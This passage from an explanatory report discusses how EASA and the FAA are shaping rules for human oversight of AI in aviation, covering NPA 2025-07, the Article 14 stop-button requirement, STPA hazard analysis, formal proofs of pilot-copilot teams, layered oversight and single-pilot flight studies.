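The *Concept Paper* is guidance, but EASA can draw on it when approving individual projects. On 10 November 2025, EASA took a step towards formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and these could later extend to more areas of aviation.

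The notice covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA gave the industry three months to comment. A second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's list of regulations for the wider project includes those on aircrew, controller licensing and air traffic management.

The training company CAE reads the first notice as high-level requirements that don't depend on a particular technology, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Such requirements will stay useful longer than rules about one kind of neural network. But they leave the hardest decisions for later, such as how much evidence is needed to show that controllers can oversee a particular assistant.

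In September 2026, EASA still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper*, which it had released on 3 June, as proposals. On 5 December, EASA's website still called the latter "Proposed Issue 3".

#### What Issue 3 adds

The 2024 paper covered supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. In Issue 3, EASA extends the guidance to Level 3, symbolic AI (which reasons from stored knowledge), and reinforcement learning, which was used to train some of the agents that flew the X-62A.

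*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post on the opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring in place of a person. Delegated oversight makes sense when events move too fast for a person, but calling it human oversight would be misleading because no person is watching.

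Issue 3 also introduces the idea of a net safety benefit, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). If a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level required of the system by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 2 ruled out any such reduction for items inside a learned component.

This addresses a real problem, because a regulator who considers only what happens when a system fails might reject one that prevents ten accidents and causes one. But the developer would have to count the accidents caused by people relying on the system, which are hard to measure in advance. The post says developers could gather data in "shadow operations". If nobody acts on the system's outputs during these operations, the data can show how often the system is wrong, but not whether controllers stop checking its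 outputs once they depend on it.

Aviation professionals are cautious about AI. When EASA (2025) surveyed them about eight hypothetical uses, their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. Respondents worried that human skills would fade, and a strong majority wanted regulators to supervise the technology closely. These answers show what professionals will accept, but not what they can safely oversee.

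### How Article 14 reaches aviation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It affects aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that later aviation rules must take into account the requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 14. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) anticipated this route while the Act was still a proposal, and NPA 2025-07 is the first result.

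The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Aviation needs its own version of the stop button because an aircraft in flight can't stop moving the way a factory robot can. If a controller switches off the conflict assistant, the aircraft keep converging and the controller has to solve every conflict by hand. A safe state would therefore require a working conventional system, little enough traffic for the controller to handle, and a clear display of which instructions the assistant has already sent.

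Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness by itself is a weak protection, because the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. EASA's objectives go further, covering the timing of advice, the design of the display and the division of tasks.

According to the blog post, EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14. Remote oversight fits the Article's wording if the person gets the alert in time. Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with a rule about natural persons, unless people also supervise the technical overseer. EASA may have some freedom because the Article applies to aviation through sector rules, but it will have to explain how people remain in control.

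### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) gives principles for developing approval methods, such as building on existing aviation rules, using industry standards, and gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. It does not define levels of AI or set detailed objectives for operators. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from AI that keeps learning. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval.

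The FAA and EASA differ most over the idea of a machine teammate. One of the FAA's principles is to avoid personifying AI and treat it as a tool for which people are responsible. EASA also warns against personification, but it has objectives for systems that negotiate, argue for a solution and share awareness with a pilot.

Kaliardos's argument for testable wording supports the FAA's approach, while EASA's approach makes developers consider how people will behave with a system that talks and argues. The two approaches may become more similar, since American and European standards bodies are working together on a standard for learned systems in aviation.

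The FAA's best-known later step has been to use AI itself, in the traffic-planning tool SMART. EASA's guidance would call for records of how operators interact with such a tool, including the overrides that members of Congress asked about. But SMART is already in service, while EASA's objectives are still mostly proposals and not yet binding.

### Analysing the whole control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts from the commands and feedback that pass between people and machines. In many other hazard analyses, analysts list a system's parts and consider how each one might fail. Those analyses can miss accidents in which every part worked as its designers intended.

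An analyst works through four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a collision, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two aircraft flying too close together.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, work out when giving it, omitting it, mistiming it or ending it at the wrong moment would be unsafe.
4. Find out why that might happen, including what a person or a program might wrongly take to be true.

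The third step looks like this for the conflict assistant and the controller who can veto it.

| How control becomes unsafe | Assistant's turn | Controller's veto |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | It orders no turn when one is necessary | The controller doesn't cancel a wrong turn |
| Given when unsafe | The turn creates a conflict with a third aircraft | The controller cancels a turn that was necessary |
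| Wrong time or order | The turn comes after the controller has already ordered a descent | The cancellation comes after the pilot has started turning |
| Wrong duration | The aircraft resumes its route before the other has passed | The controller leaves the assistant off after the problem is over |

The fourth step can reveal problems such as the late cancellation. The controller might press the cancel button after the message has gone to the pilot, while the screen still shows the turn as pending. No component has failed, but the controller thinks the turn is cancelled while the pilot is flying it. The design therefore needs to show accurately when the message is sent, and to let the controller send the pilot a new instruction after that.

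A diagram of the control structure at Überlingen would have shown the Tupolev's crew receiving commands from both the controller and TCAS, with no line sending the TCAS instruction to the controller. The importance of this is easier to see after the collision, but an analyst following the method would at least have had to consider what happens when the two commands conflict.

STPA can support an approval by turning these scenarios into requirements that engineers can test, but it doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios are. An analyst might list "the controller doesn't cancel a wrong turn" and add a brighter warning, but the regulator would still need an experiment to learn how often controllers miss the warning.

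### Proving that a team behaves correctly

Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that a person and a machine will behave correctly together. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a simulated air taxi with a pilot and a software copilot. The copilot used rules written by engineers, not machine learning.

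In one scenario, tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable. The aircraft can also find its position with a laser sensor or an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's motion. The copilot treats a sensor as reliable if its reading roughly matches that of at least one other sensor. If the sensor in use becomes unreliable, the copilot tells the pilot and recommends another, but switches only if the pilot agrees.

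In the second scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot breaks off the landing, and the copilot suggests another site and gives its reasons. The pilot can accept the suggestion or ask for alternatives.

The researchers wrote down what the copilot must do and what they expected of the pilot. A program then checked whether the properties they wanted for the team followed from these statements:

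copilot meets its requirements + pilot meets expectations ⇒ team has the property

One proven property is that an unreliable sensor can remain in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor became unreliable at that moment, or no reliable sensor was available just before.

The researchers next translated the copilot's rules into a form that another program could check, and ran 24 checks on the sensor scenario and 26 on the landing scenario. This work, together with the simulations and the proof about the team, uncovered nine errors. For example, the copilot could recommend a sensor without checking that it was reliable, and in some places it missed the pilot's reply. Such errors could easily go unnoticed in a few successful simulator flights.

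#### What the proof assumes about the pilot

In the model, the pilot always answers a sensor warning at the next step of the calculation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers, such as those from a pilot with a high workload, for future work. If a real pilot failed to answer one warning in 20 on time, the proof would not cover those cases, which may well be the dangerous ones.

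The model allows for the pilot's answer to be wrong. If the pilot wrongly rejects a warning and keeps using a bad sensor, the team still satisfies every property. The proof therefore shows that the software preserves the pilot's authority, but not that the pilot uses it well.

It also has a technical weakness when two sensors have the same error. Their readings would agree, so the copilot would treat both as reliable and reject the one that was right. The proof would still hold, because the copilot would be following its definition of "reliable".

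A proof like this still helps certification by making the assumptions about the operator explicit. A regulator can read "the pilot answers at once" and ask for a simulator trial that measures how often pilots do. The method would be harder to apply to a learned copilot, and the researchers leave extending it to systems that learn for future work.

### Oversight above the controller

A controller can judge an AI assistant's suggestions one at a time but can't easily see that they have been getting slightly worse for a month. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers look for patterns and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

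The framework suggests a larger role for the control room supervisor. EASA already lists the supervisor among the people who may need explanations from an AI system. With the conflict assistant, a controller would cancel a bad turn, and the supervisor would notice if three controllers had cancelled similar turns that afternoon. The supervisor could then switch the assistant off for that sector, reduce the traffic and report the pattern to the developer. The aviation authority could check that the developer responded.

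Gaube and colleagues also list what an overseer needs. The right information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority and skill to act, and an action that can still work in the time left. A supervisor who sees the pattern but has no power to switch the assistant off does not meet these requirements, and neither does one who learns about the pattern the next morning.

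The researchers turned the framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on air traffic control, hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The same could happen in a control room if controllers assume the supervisor is watching the assistant and the supervisor assumes the controllers are. These exercises show that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they didn't measure whether it reduces harm, which is how Gaube and colleagues themselves define effective oversight.

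### Flying with fewer pilots

EASA has already assessed a proposal to remove a human checker, the second pilot at the controls. Manufacturers including Airbus and Dassault had been exploring long flights on which one pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. A more ambitious version would have only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of whether such flights could be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls, and published the conclusions in 2025.

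The researchers assessed the hazards of having one pilot on duty and ways to reduce them. The pilot might become incapacitated, fall asleep, or need to leave the controls to use the toilet. Nobody would cross-check the pilot's actions. The resting pilot could come back to help, but people think slowly just after waking, and this pilot would also have to catch up on what had happened.

The study concluded that, with current cockpits, the researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate a level of safety equal to today's two-pilot operations. In certification, the people proposing a change have to show that it is safe enough, so a lack of evidence is a reason to refuse even without proof that the flights would cause more accidents.

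Pilots' unions welcomed the conclusion as support for keeping two pilots at the controls. Because it refers to current cockpits, manufacturers could try again with better technology. EASA's guidance gives a virtual co-pilot as an example of Level 2B. A virtual co-pilot that mainly supports the pilot's own decisions couldn't replace the second pilot's checks, because it would have to catch errors that the first pilot misses and keep doing so when that pilot is tired or unconscious.

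### When nobody could do the job

Rules can require human oversight that no person can provide. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight is sometimes not humanly possible, and that a poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The organisation then appears to have a safeguard, and the operator gets the blame when it fails.

Remote supervision at Level 3A could easily create such a job. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each drone raises an alert at random about once every two hours, and each alert takes three minutes to handle. The supervisor will get about ten alerts an hour and spend only 30 minutes on them, but because that is half the time, about half of the alerts will arrive while an earlier one is still waiting or in progress. If a storm triggers all 20 alerts at once, the last drone will wait 57 minutes.

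The operator would formally meet a rule that the supervisor must be able to override any drone after an alert, because the override button works for all of them. To make the supervisor's role realistic, the operator would need to assign fewer drones to each supervisor, or use drones that could land or hold safely without help for an hour.

In September 2026, EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human in the loop "is not enough". It called for a "clear and workable human role", with suitable training, alerts, and means of override and recovery. It also suggested that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible when automation is advanced.

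These are the right questions, but a developer can't answer them by describing the role. Aviation regulators have traditionally avoided putting a probability on human error, and according to EASA's account of the existing cockpit guidance, predicting one is impossible. No one can give an exact figure for every situation, but a developer can test whether operators respond in time to a particular set of realistic failures, report how many did not, and show that the aircraft stays safe in those cases.
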